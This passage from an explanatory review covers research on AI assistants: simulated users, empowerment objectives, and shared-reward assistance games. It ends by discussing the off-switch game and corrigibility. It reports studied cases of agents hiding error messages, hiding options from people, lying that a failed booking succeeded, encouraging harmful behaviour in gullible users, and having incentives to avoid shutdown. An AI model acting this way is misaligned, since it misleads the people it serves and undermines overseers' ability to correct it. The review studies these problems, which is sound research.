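| Fine-tuned on messages only | Outside judge | 40.6% ± 0.2 | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuned on messages and evaluations | Outside judge | 41.1% ± 1.0 | 5.5 |
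| Fine-tuned on messages and evaluations | Its own ratings | 41.4% ± 0.6 | 2.5 |

The clear benefit is that training takes less than half as much computing. The trained agents differ little in quality. The margins of error come from sampling each finished agent's replies three times, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

The choice of simulated user also mattered much less here. With an outside judge, the user fine-tuned on messages alone was 0.8 points better than role-play. In Suh and colleagues' experiment with a 1.5B agent, the fine-tuned user was 5.1 points better than role-play 2, which also had real opening messages. The shorter conversations and smaller simulated users may explain the smaller difference, but nobody has tested either explanation.

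No real people used the trained agents. The only human data were the WildChat messages and a separate set of 909 conversations rated by their participants. On those conversations, the 4B simulated user's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with the participants' ratings (1 would mean identical rankings), compared with 0.24 for a role-playing model of the same size. At 27B, fine-tuning gave no significant advantage.

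### Errors that the simulated user and the agent share

Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the ratings that the simulated user learned from and also judged which WildBench requirements the finished agents had met. If Gemini overrates replies with tidy headings, the simulated user learns to do the same, the agent learns to add headings, and Gemini scores them highly again in the final test. All the scores go up, even though a person who wanted three plain sentences gets a worse answer.

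Suh and colleagues used different judges for training and testing on WildBench, but this helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated an agent much more human-like than people did after talking to it, and that other language models were generally too generous in similar ways.

Taking the reward from the simulated user also removes a possible check. An outside judge may give a poor reply a low score even if the simulated user accepts it, but when one network writes the user's messages and sets the reward, the same misjudgement can affect both. Naous and colleagues also told Gemini to consider only what a person could notice at a glance. This makes the ratings more realistic, but an agent trained on them is penalised little or not at all for errors the person wouldn't see.

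Training makes such errors more serious because the agent keeps whatever behaviour earns reward, including behaviour that works only on the simulated user. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives an example from robotics. Its learned simulators predicted recorded walking accurately, but none of the 10,000 recorded rows included a fall. Robot policies trained in some of these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes tested with actual physics.

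Conversation logs have similar gaps. The people in WildChat were responding to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a simulated user trained on their messages has to predict how people would react to a new kind of reply. These predictions may get worse as training changes the agent. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only a few messages, so that fewer errors build up. But the agent then gets less practice at asking questions that help later in the conversation. They also suggest retraining the simulated user on new conversations between people and the current agent, but this requires much of the data collection that simulation was supposed to avoid.

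Training can also combine simulated users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports that two simulated users with complementary behaviours come closer to the range of real behaviour together than either does alone. For testing, Zhou and colleagues recommend first using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order.

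## Can an agent help without working out the goal?

Most of the agents described so far have to infer what the person wants, so a poor human model or an unrealistic simulated user can lead them to the wrong goal. Some researchers avoid the inference altogether. They train the agent to increase the person's *empowerment*, which is roughly how much the person's own actions can affect what happens later. For example, an agent that clears boxes out of a corridor helps someone who is going to the kitchen and someone who is going to the garden, and it doesn't need to know which of them it is helping. (The helper in Isa and colleagues' circle game doesn't infer a goal either, but it relies on the person to find the best setting.)

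### Counting rooms

Formally, empowerment is the *mutual information* between the person's actions and the later state of the world:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the person's action and S is the later state. H(S) is the uncertainty about S, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. With n equally likely states, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits.

Suppose a person in a hall can reach two rooms and is equally likely to choose either. There is 1 bit of uncertainty about which room they will enter, and none once they have chosen, so their empowerment is 1 bit. The hall also has two closed doors. The agent opens one, which leads to two more rooms. The person can now reach four rooms, and if they are equally likely to choose any of them, their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

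This assumes that the person always ends up in the room they chose. Suppose instead that half the time something sends them to one of the four rooms at random. They then reach the chosen room with probability 0.625, and their empowerment drops to about 0.45 bits. By this measure, they would be better off with only two rooms that they could always reach, which would give them 1 bit.

The original definition of empowerment, from 2005, uses the highest mutual information the person could achieve by varying their actions. More recent work uses *effective empowerment*, which is based on how the person actually behaves. If someone always goes to the kitchen, their effective empowerment is zero even if every door is open, because their action carries no information. An agent can therefore increase this measure only if people do different things on different occasions.

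### Training an agent to increase empowerment

Most tasks have far too many states to count like rooms. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train neural networks to recognise which later state followed from a given moment, when the alternatives are states that followed from other moments. One network sees the person's latest action and another doesn't. The agent's reward is the difference between their scores, which is approximately

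log P(later state | situation, person's action) − log P(later state | situation)

If knowing which way the person turned makes the room they end up in four times as likely, the reward is 2 bits, as in the hall. If it makes no difference, the reward is 0. Reinforcement learning then maximises the total reward over time, so the agent can learn to clear a path that the person will use later. A version that considered only the immediate reward did much worse.

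The agent never sees the person's own reward, but Myers and colleagues prove a link between the two:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

The person's average reward, J, is at least (e/β)√E. J is on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages over all the goals the person might have. E is the total effective empowerment, β measures how consistently the person chooses better actions, and e is about 2.718. With β = 10, raising E from 1 to 4 raises this minimum from about 0.27 to 0.54.

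The proof concerns the distant future. Knowing a person's action today does little to help predict where they will eventually be, except by revealing their goal. The action reveals their goal only if they would act differently with a different one, and they have reason to do so only if the choice affects their reward. High empowerment therefore implies that the person's choices are earning them reward.

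The theorem assumes that every state is reachable and that all possible preferences over states are equally likely. The second assumption is unrealistic, because it makes wanting to stand in a particular corner as likely as wanting to be in the kitchen. The result also concerns an average over goals, so it guarantees nothing for a person with one particular goal.

The researchers first tested the method on a small grid, where a simulated person walked to a goal and the agent could move blocks out of the way. With two blocks, the method eventually did about as well as AvE, an earlier method that estimates empowerment from how widely random movements spread out. With five or more blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an agent that acted at random.

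They then used the Overcooked kitchen, with a cloned human as the partner. These are the average scores:

| Layout | Empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The empowerment agent did best on all three layouts. But the agent that inferred a reward barely matched the random agent on two layouts and did much worse on the third, so this is weak evidence against goal inference in general. AssistanceZero shows that an agent can infer a goal and be useful. Scores on Coordination Ring were also very low. If a soup earns the usual 20 points, even the best pair delivered fewer than one soup every two games. No real people took part in either test.

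### Leaving the choices to the person

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant that suggests the next piece of text as a programmer types. Such assistants often start well and then make a wrong assumption, so the programmer accepts a long suggestion and then has to spend time repairing it. The researchers wanted the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

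They take a finished program, pick a random point in it, and train the assistant to produce the text that actually came next, up to a cut-off. A language model π̂ sets the cut-off. The assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch of i tokens for which

−log₂ π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η

This means the model must give the whole stretch a probability above 2^(−η). Suppose it gives the next four tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.97, 0.9 and 0.4. The probability of the stretch is then 0.95 for one token, 0.92 for two, 0.83 for three and 0.33 for four. In the simulated tests η was 0.32, which puts the limit at about 0.80, so the assistant would learn to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the person.

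The rule relates to empowerment because predictable text carries little information about how the program will develop, so the programmer gives up little influence by letting the assistant write it. However, the rule measures how hard the text is to predict, not how much it matters. For example, the wording of a comment may be harder to predict than a choice between two algorithms.

The method needs no ratings, only text. For the main experiment, the text was 4,138 programs that another language model, Gemma-3-27B, had written for programming-contest questions. The same model then played the programmer on 554 new problems. With a trained Llama-3.1-8B assistant it solved 17.6% of them, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative using the same base model. (The abstract gives an average gain of 192% over imitation. In the paper's table for this simulated programmer, the three assistants average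 about 110–120% over versions that imitated a fixed number of tokens.)

The share of suggestions that a programmer accepts can be a misleading measure of how much an assistant helps. When a different language model acted as the programmer, it accepted 54% of the suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens and 32% of those from the trained assistant. Yet it solved 28% of the problems with the trained assistant and 16% with the untrained one.

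In the user study, eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, one of which was to simulate a player walking on a grid with lava squares. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B, but one had no additional training and was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

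| | Trained for empowerment | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| People who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in enjoyment (p = 0.015), acceptance and deletion were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. 17 of the 18 participants said they had to delete the trained assistant's work less often.

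People accepted a higher share of the trained assistant's suggestions but fewer in total. Multiplying the figures gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person, compared with 21 from the untrained assistant. People in the study found the trained assistant less annoying, but Ellis and colleagues don't report whether it helped people solve more of the problem. The results also can't separate the benefit of stopping in the right places from the benefit of suggesting less.

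The assistant in the user study was also less cautious than the one in the simulations. The researchers set η to 4 after a pilot study, so a stretch needed a probability of only 1/16. During training, a stretch could include three choices between two equally likely options before reaching the cut-off. People evidently liked an assistant that made some choices for them.

### Rewarding the agent for the person's success

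Designers who know what people want can reward the agent directly for providing it. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in Honor of Kings, a battle game between teams of five. They asked 30 experienced players what they hoped to achieve in a match. The most popular answer was a high personal performance score, ahead of winning. Players also wanted to take part in more of the action, have more highlight moments and collect more resources.

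The researchers started with an agent that already played to win and trained it further to maximise

G + αG_H

where G is the agent's return from its original task, G_H is the person's return from their own goals, and α, set to 2, is the weight on the latter. In tests with a simulated player, the player did better on all four personal goals, but the team won far fewer matches. The agent had learned to follow the player around for the whole game.

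This is another credit assignment problem. A good player will have highlight moments without any help, and the agent receives the reward for those too. If the agent happens to be standing nearby each time, training can reinforce standing nearby.

The solution is to reward the agent only for the difference it makes. A network first learns how much of G_H the player can expect from each situation with the original agent. The new agent's *gain* is the player's return minus this baseline. Training then credits the agent's action with the gain minus the average positive gain in that situation. Suppose the baseline is 10 and the average positive gain is 2. If the player earns 13, the gain is 3 and the credit is +1. If the player earns the usual 10, the gain is 0 and the credit is −2, so an agent that just follows a successful player is not rewarded. Half of the training games contained only agents,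 to preserve the ability to win.

A standard result in reinforcement learning is that subtracting an amount that depends only on the situation, not on the agent's action, leaves the average training update unchanged. In theory, the subtraction therefore doesn't change which behaviour is best. It probably works because real training uses a limited number of noisy games, where misplaced credit can do lasting damage.

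The 30 players then tried the new agent and the original one, in 20 matches each. The averages were:

| | Top 1% of players, original agent | Top 1%, new agent | Top 30%, original agent | Top 30%, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Performance score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlight moments | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |

Players won slightly fewer matches with the new agent but rated the experience more highly. With so few matches, the drop in wins could be due to chance, though the new agent also won slightly less often in 10,000 simulated games. The agent that followed players around won so rarely that Gao and colleagues didn't test it with real people.

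This approach only works if the designers measure the right things. They learned from the survey that players cared about more than winning. The cooking agents missed this kind of preference when they spoiled the tomato soups. Designers don't need a survey to build an agent that maximises empowerment, but such an agent can't take the answers into account either.

### When more options are not what the person wants

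Some people want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options would have a reason to interfere. Someone trying to finish a thesis may want a robot to lock their phone in a drawer until six o'clock. This reduces what they can do next, so it lowers their empowerment. Effective empowerment ignores options that a person never uses, but it would still count using the phone, which the person wants locked away because they would otherwise use it.

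*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) replaces mutual information with a measure of people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. This measure still doesn't require the agent to know anyone's actual goal, on the grounds that goals change and behaviour doesn't reveal them reliably. But looking at the phone is a possible goal too, so this measure would presumably still count the locked drawer as a loss.

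Other people want one specific result quickly. Suppose the person has cut their hand, and the second closed door in the hall leads only to a bathroom with a first-aid kit. Opening that door would let them reach three rooms, which gives them about 1.58 bits of empowerment. Opening the first door gives them 2 bits, so an agent that maximizes empowerment and can open only one door will open the first, even though the person needs the second.

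Something like this happened in Coordination Ring. One pot was nearly full, but the empowerment agent waited for the simulated person to put an onion in the other pot and then added one there. An agent that knew the goal was soup would probably have finished the fuller pot. A programmer who wants any working version of a standard function may also prefer to get it all at once, without making each choice.

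Increasing someone's options is most useful when the agent has little idea what they want, much as the robot in the pie example could start on the crust before it knew the filling. Once the goal is fairly clear, or the agent could learn it by asking one question, an agent that ignores the goal misses an easy way to help.

### When one person's options reduce another's

An agent may also share its surroundings with people it isn't trying to help. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reported that an agent trained to empower one person can reduce the influence of another. A revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), compares this agent with one trained to help the first person reach their goal.

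Both agents work on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walk to a goal, which moves elsewhere when they reach it. The agent's reward takes no account of the bystander. The researchers say that the agent *disempowers* the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment than with an agent that acts at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 generated layouts per row:

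| What the agent can do | Trained for the user's empowerment | Trained for the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. The agent trained for the user's goal learned to freeze the bystander repeatedly when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment agent had less incentive to do this because its reward was calculated as if the bystander moved at random. Its better record in that row may therefore depend on how the researchers estimated empowerment.

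The lower percentages are hard to interpret. The definition counts any loss, however small, so if the researchers applied it as written, random variation alone could produce a rate near 50%. The loss is also relative to a random agent, which will sometimes move a box by accident. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, so the trained agent counted as disempowering the bystander just by leaving the box in place. In another layout, though, the empowerment agent pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal, which clearly made the bystander worse off.

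The researchers also tried rewarding the agent for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, in 110 layouts where each person had to fetch a key before reaching a goal. When the agent considered only the user, it disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those 106 layouts, the combined reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The sum gives both people equal weight, and any choice of weights is at least as hard to justify here as when adding up several people's goals. The agent would also have to know which actions every bystander can take, which is unlikely in a busy hospital corridor.

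## Why might an agent with a shared goal hide information or steer the person?

An agent that shares the person's reward seems to have no motive to deceive them, because a lie that leads the person to a worse decision also lowers the agent's reward. Laidlaw and colleagues relied on this argument when they proposed assistance games as a way to make language-model assistants less deceptive.

The argument assumes that the agent is maximising the person's true reward and that it correctly predicts how the person will act. Training on approval breaks the first assumption. The second fails if, for example, a navigation agent wrongly expects a driver to panic at news of ice on the road. The agent may keep quiet to protect the driver, who then takes a bend too fast.

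Even when both premises hold, they only rule out hiding things in ways that leave the person worse off. An agent may still have a reason to hide something, because doing so can sometimes get the person more reward.

### What the person can see

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) works out when this happens. In the original assistance game, both parties see the full state of the world. In a *partially observable assistance game*, each party gets its own observation after every round. The probabilities of these observations depend on the new state and on both parties' actions, so the agent can affect what the person sees. As in the original game, the goal is hidden from the agent and both parties share the same reward.

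An action counts as *observation interference* if the agent could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the person more information. One observation is more informative than another if the person could produce the second from the first without knowing the state, but not the first from the second. For example, a person can blur a sharp photograph but can't recover all its detail from the blurred copy. The requirement of equal effects excludes cases where the agent is just too busy to explain.

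An agent with no private information never needs to interfere with what the person sees. If the person would do better with a blurred photograph than a sharp one, they can blur the sharp one themselves.

In one example, an agent installs a software package on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The machine keeps no log unless the agent turns logging on first. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the package is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 on average, so the person should skip it and score 0. With a log, the person can check whether the installation worked and skip the experiment if it failed, which scores 0.5 on average. The best agent therefore turns logging on, even though the log will show its failures.

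### Hiding things for the person's benefit

The result changes when the agent knows something the person doesn't. In another example, the person asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips, and picks one to install. They earn 1 point if that version works with the other software on the machine. Only the agent knows which versions are compatible, and all it can do is remove versions from the list.

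Suppose four versions are available and one is compatible. With the full list, the person has a one in four chance of picking it, so they can expect 0.25 points on average. If the agent removes the other three, the person gets the full point. In every optimal pair of policies for this game, the agent removes versions. The person doesn't need to know that it did, because they can install any version on the list.

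Whether the person has lost information depends on what they know about the agent. Someone who knows that it removes incompatible versions learns from the short list which ones work, but someone who doesn't know this can't tell why items are missing. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, assuming that the person knows the agent's policy. They prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies without this kind of interference.

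An agent may also interfere to find out what the person wants. Suppose the person has to run a job on one of two computers with ordinary processors (CPUs), one made by AMD and the other by Intel. The person's choice will reveal which brand they prefer. But the agent will later have to choose for the person between a CPU machine and one built around graphics chips (GPUs), and that choice matters far more. So the agent makes one of the two computers look like a GPU machine and watches which one the person picks.

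In the paper's version, the right brand is worth 1 point now and the right type of machine is worth 10 later. If the agent considers both types equally likely, an honest display earns 1 + 5 = 6 points on average. The false one earns 0.5 + 10 = 10.5, because the person gets the brand they like only half the time but the agent always chooses correctly later. (These totals are arithmetic from the paper's payoffs.)

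A third reason to interfere is that people make mistakes. Suppose a command has two possible settings. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The agent can show the person the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that only says which setting is better. The human model is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones. It picks the better setting with probability

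e^(βu) / (e^(βu) + 1)

where u is the expected difference in value and β measures how precisely the person chooses. With β = 1, the results are:

| What the agent shows | Chance of choosing correctly | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, better setting worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, better setting worth 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, average of the two cases | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 98.2% | 3.93 |

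The summary does slightly better because the person doesn't know when the choice is unimportant, so they are never careless. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include the manual's length.

The advantage depends on β. For a person with β = 0.25, the manual is worth about 3.26 and the summary about 2.92. An agent that overestimated this person's precision would hide the manual and make them worse off, so a mistake in the agent's model of the person can undo the benefit of a shared reward.

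The three incentives disappear under different conditions:

| Reason to interfere | If the person plays optimally | If the two can communicate freely |
|---|---|---|
| To pass on what only the agent knows | Remains | Disappears |
| To find out what the person wants | Disappears | Disappears |
| To make up for the person's mistakes | Disappears | Remains |

In the two-computer example, playing optimally would mean using a code, such as picking the first computer to mean "I prefer GPUs". Few people would think of this, so letting them state their preference is the more realistic solution. Communication doesn't help in the manual example, because the agent already knows what the person wants and neither has anything private to share.

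Free communication is also an idealisation, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them. Emmons and colleagues therefore expect interference to matter even for agents that can send text. Still, an agent that shortens a list could usually tell the person in one line what it left out.

They also tested how the incentive varies in a simulated shopping game. Each of five products has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees one quality of every product. The agent sees the other quality of some products and can hide products from the person. When the agent had no private information, each hidden product lowered the average reward. The number of products worth hiding increased as the agent had more private information.

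When the simulated person chose almost at random, the best agent hid four of the five products, in effect making the choice for them. By arithmetic again, this raises the average value from 1 to about 1.21 with two private observations. But a person who always picked the best product they could see would average about 1.33 from the full list. An agent that mistook this person for one who chose at random would take over a choice that the person makes better.

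Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the agent's policy can still form accurate probabilities, even if they are less certain. But most people don't know the policies of the software they use. Someone who picks what looks like a GPU machine and gets a CPU one has been deceived in the ordinary sense, even if they benefit later.

### When the reward is approval

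An agent trained on approval has a simpler reason to hide its failures. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF with a rater who sees only part of what the agent did. The rater fills in the rest from their own beliefs and prefers whatever seems best on average. Standard RLHF then trains the agent to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the rater.

In another software installation example, with made-up payoffs, a successful installation is worth 6 points, a failed one is worth −4, and not trying is worth 0. Half of all attempts succeed. The agent can also hide error messages, which makes a failure harder to repair and lowers its value to −5.

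When the log contains no message, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose they give a hidden failure a probability of 0.2. An empty log then looks worth 0.2 × (−5) = −1, and the three options compare as follows:

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with normal error messages | 1 | 1 |
| Installs with error messages hidden | 0.5 | 2.5 |
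| Doesn't try | 0 | −1 |

RLHF therefore favours hiding the errors. It would stop doing so only if the rater gave a hidden failure a probability above 0.8.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Compared with the truly best policy, the agent makes the rater overestimate its work more on average, so its apparent value is higher.

*Overjustification* is the opposite problem, in which the agent sacrifices too much to avoid being underestimated. Suppose a second package always installs successfully and is worth 6 points. Installation normally produces no message, but the agent can produce a long log, and reading it takes 1 point away from the person. If the rater sees no message and thinks it equally likely that the package was installed or that it wasn't, the rater values the result at 3 points, compared with 5 for the long log. RLHF therefore favours the long log, even though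 the person would be better off without it.

Lang and colleagues prove that, when the state fully determines what the rater observes, at least one of these problems must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not the one that is best. A policy's apparent value is its true value plus the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. A policy that looks better than the best one but is worse must therefore have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate.

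In principle, the training algorithm could account for what the rater can't see. In four small tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version with access to the simulated rater's exact beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback there was consistent with more than one reward function. In practice, developers would also have to know what each rater believes about work the rater hasn't seen.

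### Singling out people who are easy to influence

An agent that talks to the person giving the feedback can also adapt to that person's weaknesses. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to avoid harmful replies. After each batch of conversations, the training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

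In one setting, the user asks the agent to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that only the agent can see. Simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the agent mentioned the error. The agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to continue as if there had been no error.

In another setting, which resembles therapy, users describe a temptation such as drug use, and some approve if the agent encourages them to give in. The researchers varied the share of these users, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the agent. Even when they made up only 2% of the population, the agent learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving other users appropriate advice. It also did this when the descriptions left out these users' gullibility.

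Such a small group is enough because the agent can earn more reward by treating its members differently. Suppose 2% of users approve only of encouragement and 98% approve only of honest advice. An agent that treats everyone alike can earn at most 98% approval, while one that can tell the two groups apart can earn 100%. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the agent usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it.

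This behaviour is also hard to detect. With 2% of users open to influence, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the agent stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to nudge users away from making one.

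When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write private reasoning before it replied, the model almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. Even so, an agent's claim that it hid something for the person's benefit is weak evidence that this was its reason.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show what training can do with such users, but not how common they are. The booking result needs fewer assumptions, since anyone who can't see the error might thank the agent for a booking that doesn't exist.

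A reward based on the outcome would remove the motive to lie about the booking, because a program can check whether the booking exists. It would help less with the therapy conversations, where a good outcome may take months to show and people disagree about what counts as one.

### Steering a partner in the kitchen

An agent playing Overcooked can raise the shared reward by changing what its partner does, though not by flattery, because the reward depends on the cooking. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) studies agents that learn from recordings of earlier play how to shift a partner's strategy. For example, if people in the recordings often serve soup after finding a dish beside the pot, an agent could learn to leave a dish there.

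Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, build influence into training without human recordings. Their method, *influence-based team steering* (IBTS), starts with five teams of agents that learn by playing with their own teammates. On top of the usual reward, an agent earns a bonus for each teammate equal to

max(q − ω, 0)

averaged over its teammates. Here ω is the predicted chance that the teammate will take a particular useful-looking action within the next four steps, and q is the same prediction once the agent's own action is known. If putting an onion on the counter raises this chance from 20% to 50%, the influence is 0.3. The formula is close to the empowerment reward with the roles reversed, because it measures how much the agent's action affects what its teammate does.

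Another network then learns to recognise which of the five teams the last 20 steps of play most resemble. The final agent receives a bonus for moving the game towards the style of the better teams. Suppose one team has a quality score of 1 and another has 0.4. If current play looks 30% like the better team and 70% like the other, its estimated quality is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. If the mixture is 60% and 40% ten steps later, the estimated quality is 0.76, and the agent receives half of the 0.18 increase, or 0.09.

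Rewarding cooperation directly can lower performance. When Sheng and Paleja rewarded agents for handing items to each other in a three-player kitchen, the average score was 48, compared with 105 without the bonus. They suggest that some agents got stuck exchanging items instead of making soup.

Thirty people took part in the human study. Ten played alone with an agent, and the other 20 formed ten pairs that each played with one. Everyone tried IBTS and two older agents, MEP and GAMMA, on three layouts, without talking. IBTS scored significantly higher than both on one layout for each team size:

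| Team and layout | IBTS | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, Pipeline | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Two people, Forced Coordination | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

In the Pipeline layout, ingredients have to pass through a long chain of steps before they reach a pot. Sheng and Paleja report no significant gains in the other four combinations, but each had only ten people or pairs, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

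The study also doesn't show that steering caused the gains. It didn't measure whether people changed their strategy because of the agent, and nobody played with a version of IBTS without the steering bonus. In the three-player games, participants trusted their human teammate more than any of the agents.

### Coordination or manipulation

An agent can raise its score by leaving an onion where a partner needs it, which is ordinary teamwork. If the reward is a customer's approval, an agent can also raise its score by telling the customer that a failed booking went through, which is manipulation. The score alone therefore can't distinguish teamwork from manipulation.

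One useful test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew the agent's policy. The onion passes, because a partner who knows why it is there can still pick it up. The shortened list of software versions also passes, and is even more informative to someone who knows how the agent made it. The false booking fails, because a customer who knew that the agent always reports success would check. Lang and colleagues show that a rater who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would remove the incentive for deceptive inflation, because the apparent value would then match the true value on average.

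An influence can pass this test and still be objectionable. A person who knew that the agent sometimes disguises a CPU machine as a GPU machine might still pick the one labelled GPU, so the trick would keep working, but many people would rather be asked a question than be tricked. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell people when they are withholding something and let them override it.

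The score may also leave out something the person wants. IBTS judges its practice teams by their task scores, so with the player who insists on tomato soup, it might steer towards onions. Sheng and Paleja warn that steering could favour the task over people's preferences and disrupt the way human teammates work together. (An agent might also change what people want, which makes even their later approval a doubtful guide.)

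Researchers could test some of this by telling half the participants how the agent tries to influence them. If the team's advantage disappeared in that half, it probably depended on people not knowing. Researchers could also ask participants afterwards whether they had wanted to play the way they did. The IBTS study did neither. Its questionnaire covered fluency, trust, satisfaction and the balance of work, so someone could have rated the agent highly without noticing that it had steered them.

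## Will an agent with a shared goal accept correction?

A person who finds that an agent is steering them, or building the wrong house, will want to switch it off. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A task and some understanding of what the off switch does are enough to give the agent this reason, even if it has no survival instinct.

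By contrast, an agent in an assistance game knows that it may be wrong about the goal and that the person knows the goal better. It therefore has a reason to be *corrigible*, meaning disposed to accept correction or shutdown. How strong that reason is depends on several assumptions about the agent and the person.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to a single decision. The agent is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person, U. It can do one of three things:

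- act at once without giving the person a chance to stop it, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- tell the person what it plans to do and wait, after which the person either allows the action or switches the agent off

Suppose the agent thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows U and never makes mistakes will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting for that person's decision is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, which is 4 more than acting at once because the person prevents the losses.

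Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with such a person, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out good or bad. The agent treats a press of the switch as evidence that the action was bad. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, regardless of what the action was worth, waiting would be worth only 1 point and the agent should act.

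Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This beats acting only while e is below 0.4, the agent's own chance of being wrong if it acts. The same holds for other probabilities, as long as the possible gain and loss are the same size. An agent that expects the action to be good will defer to people it thinks err less often than it would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

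Now suppose the person is Boltzmann-rational, making serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

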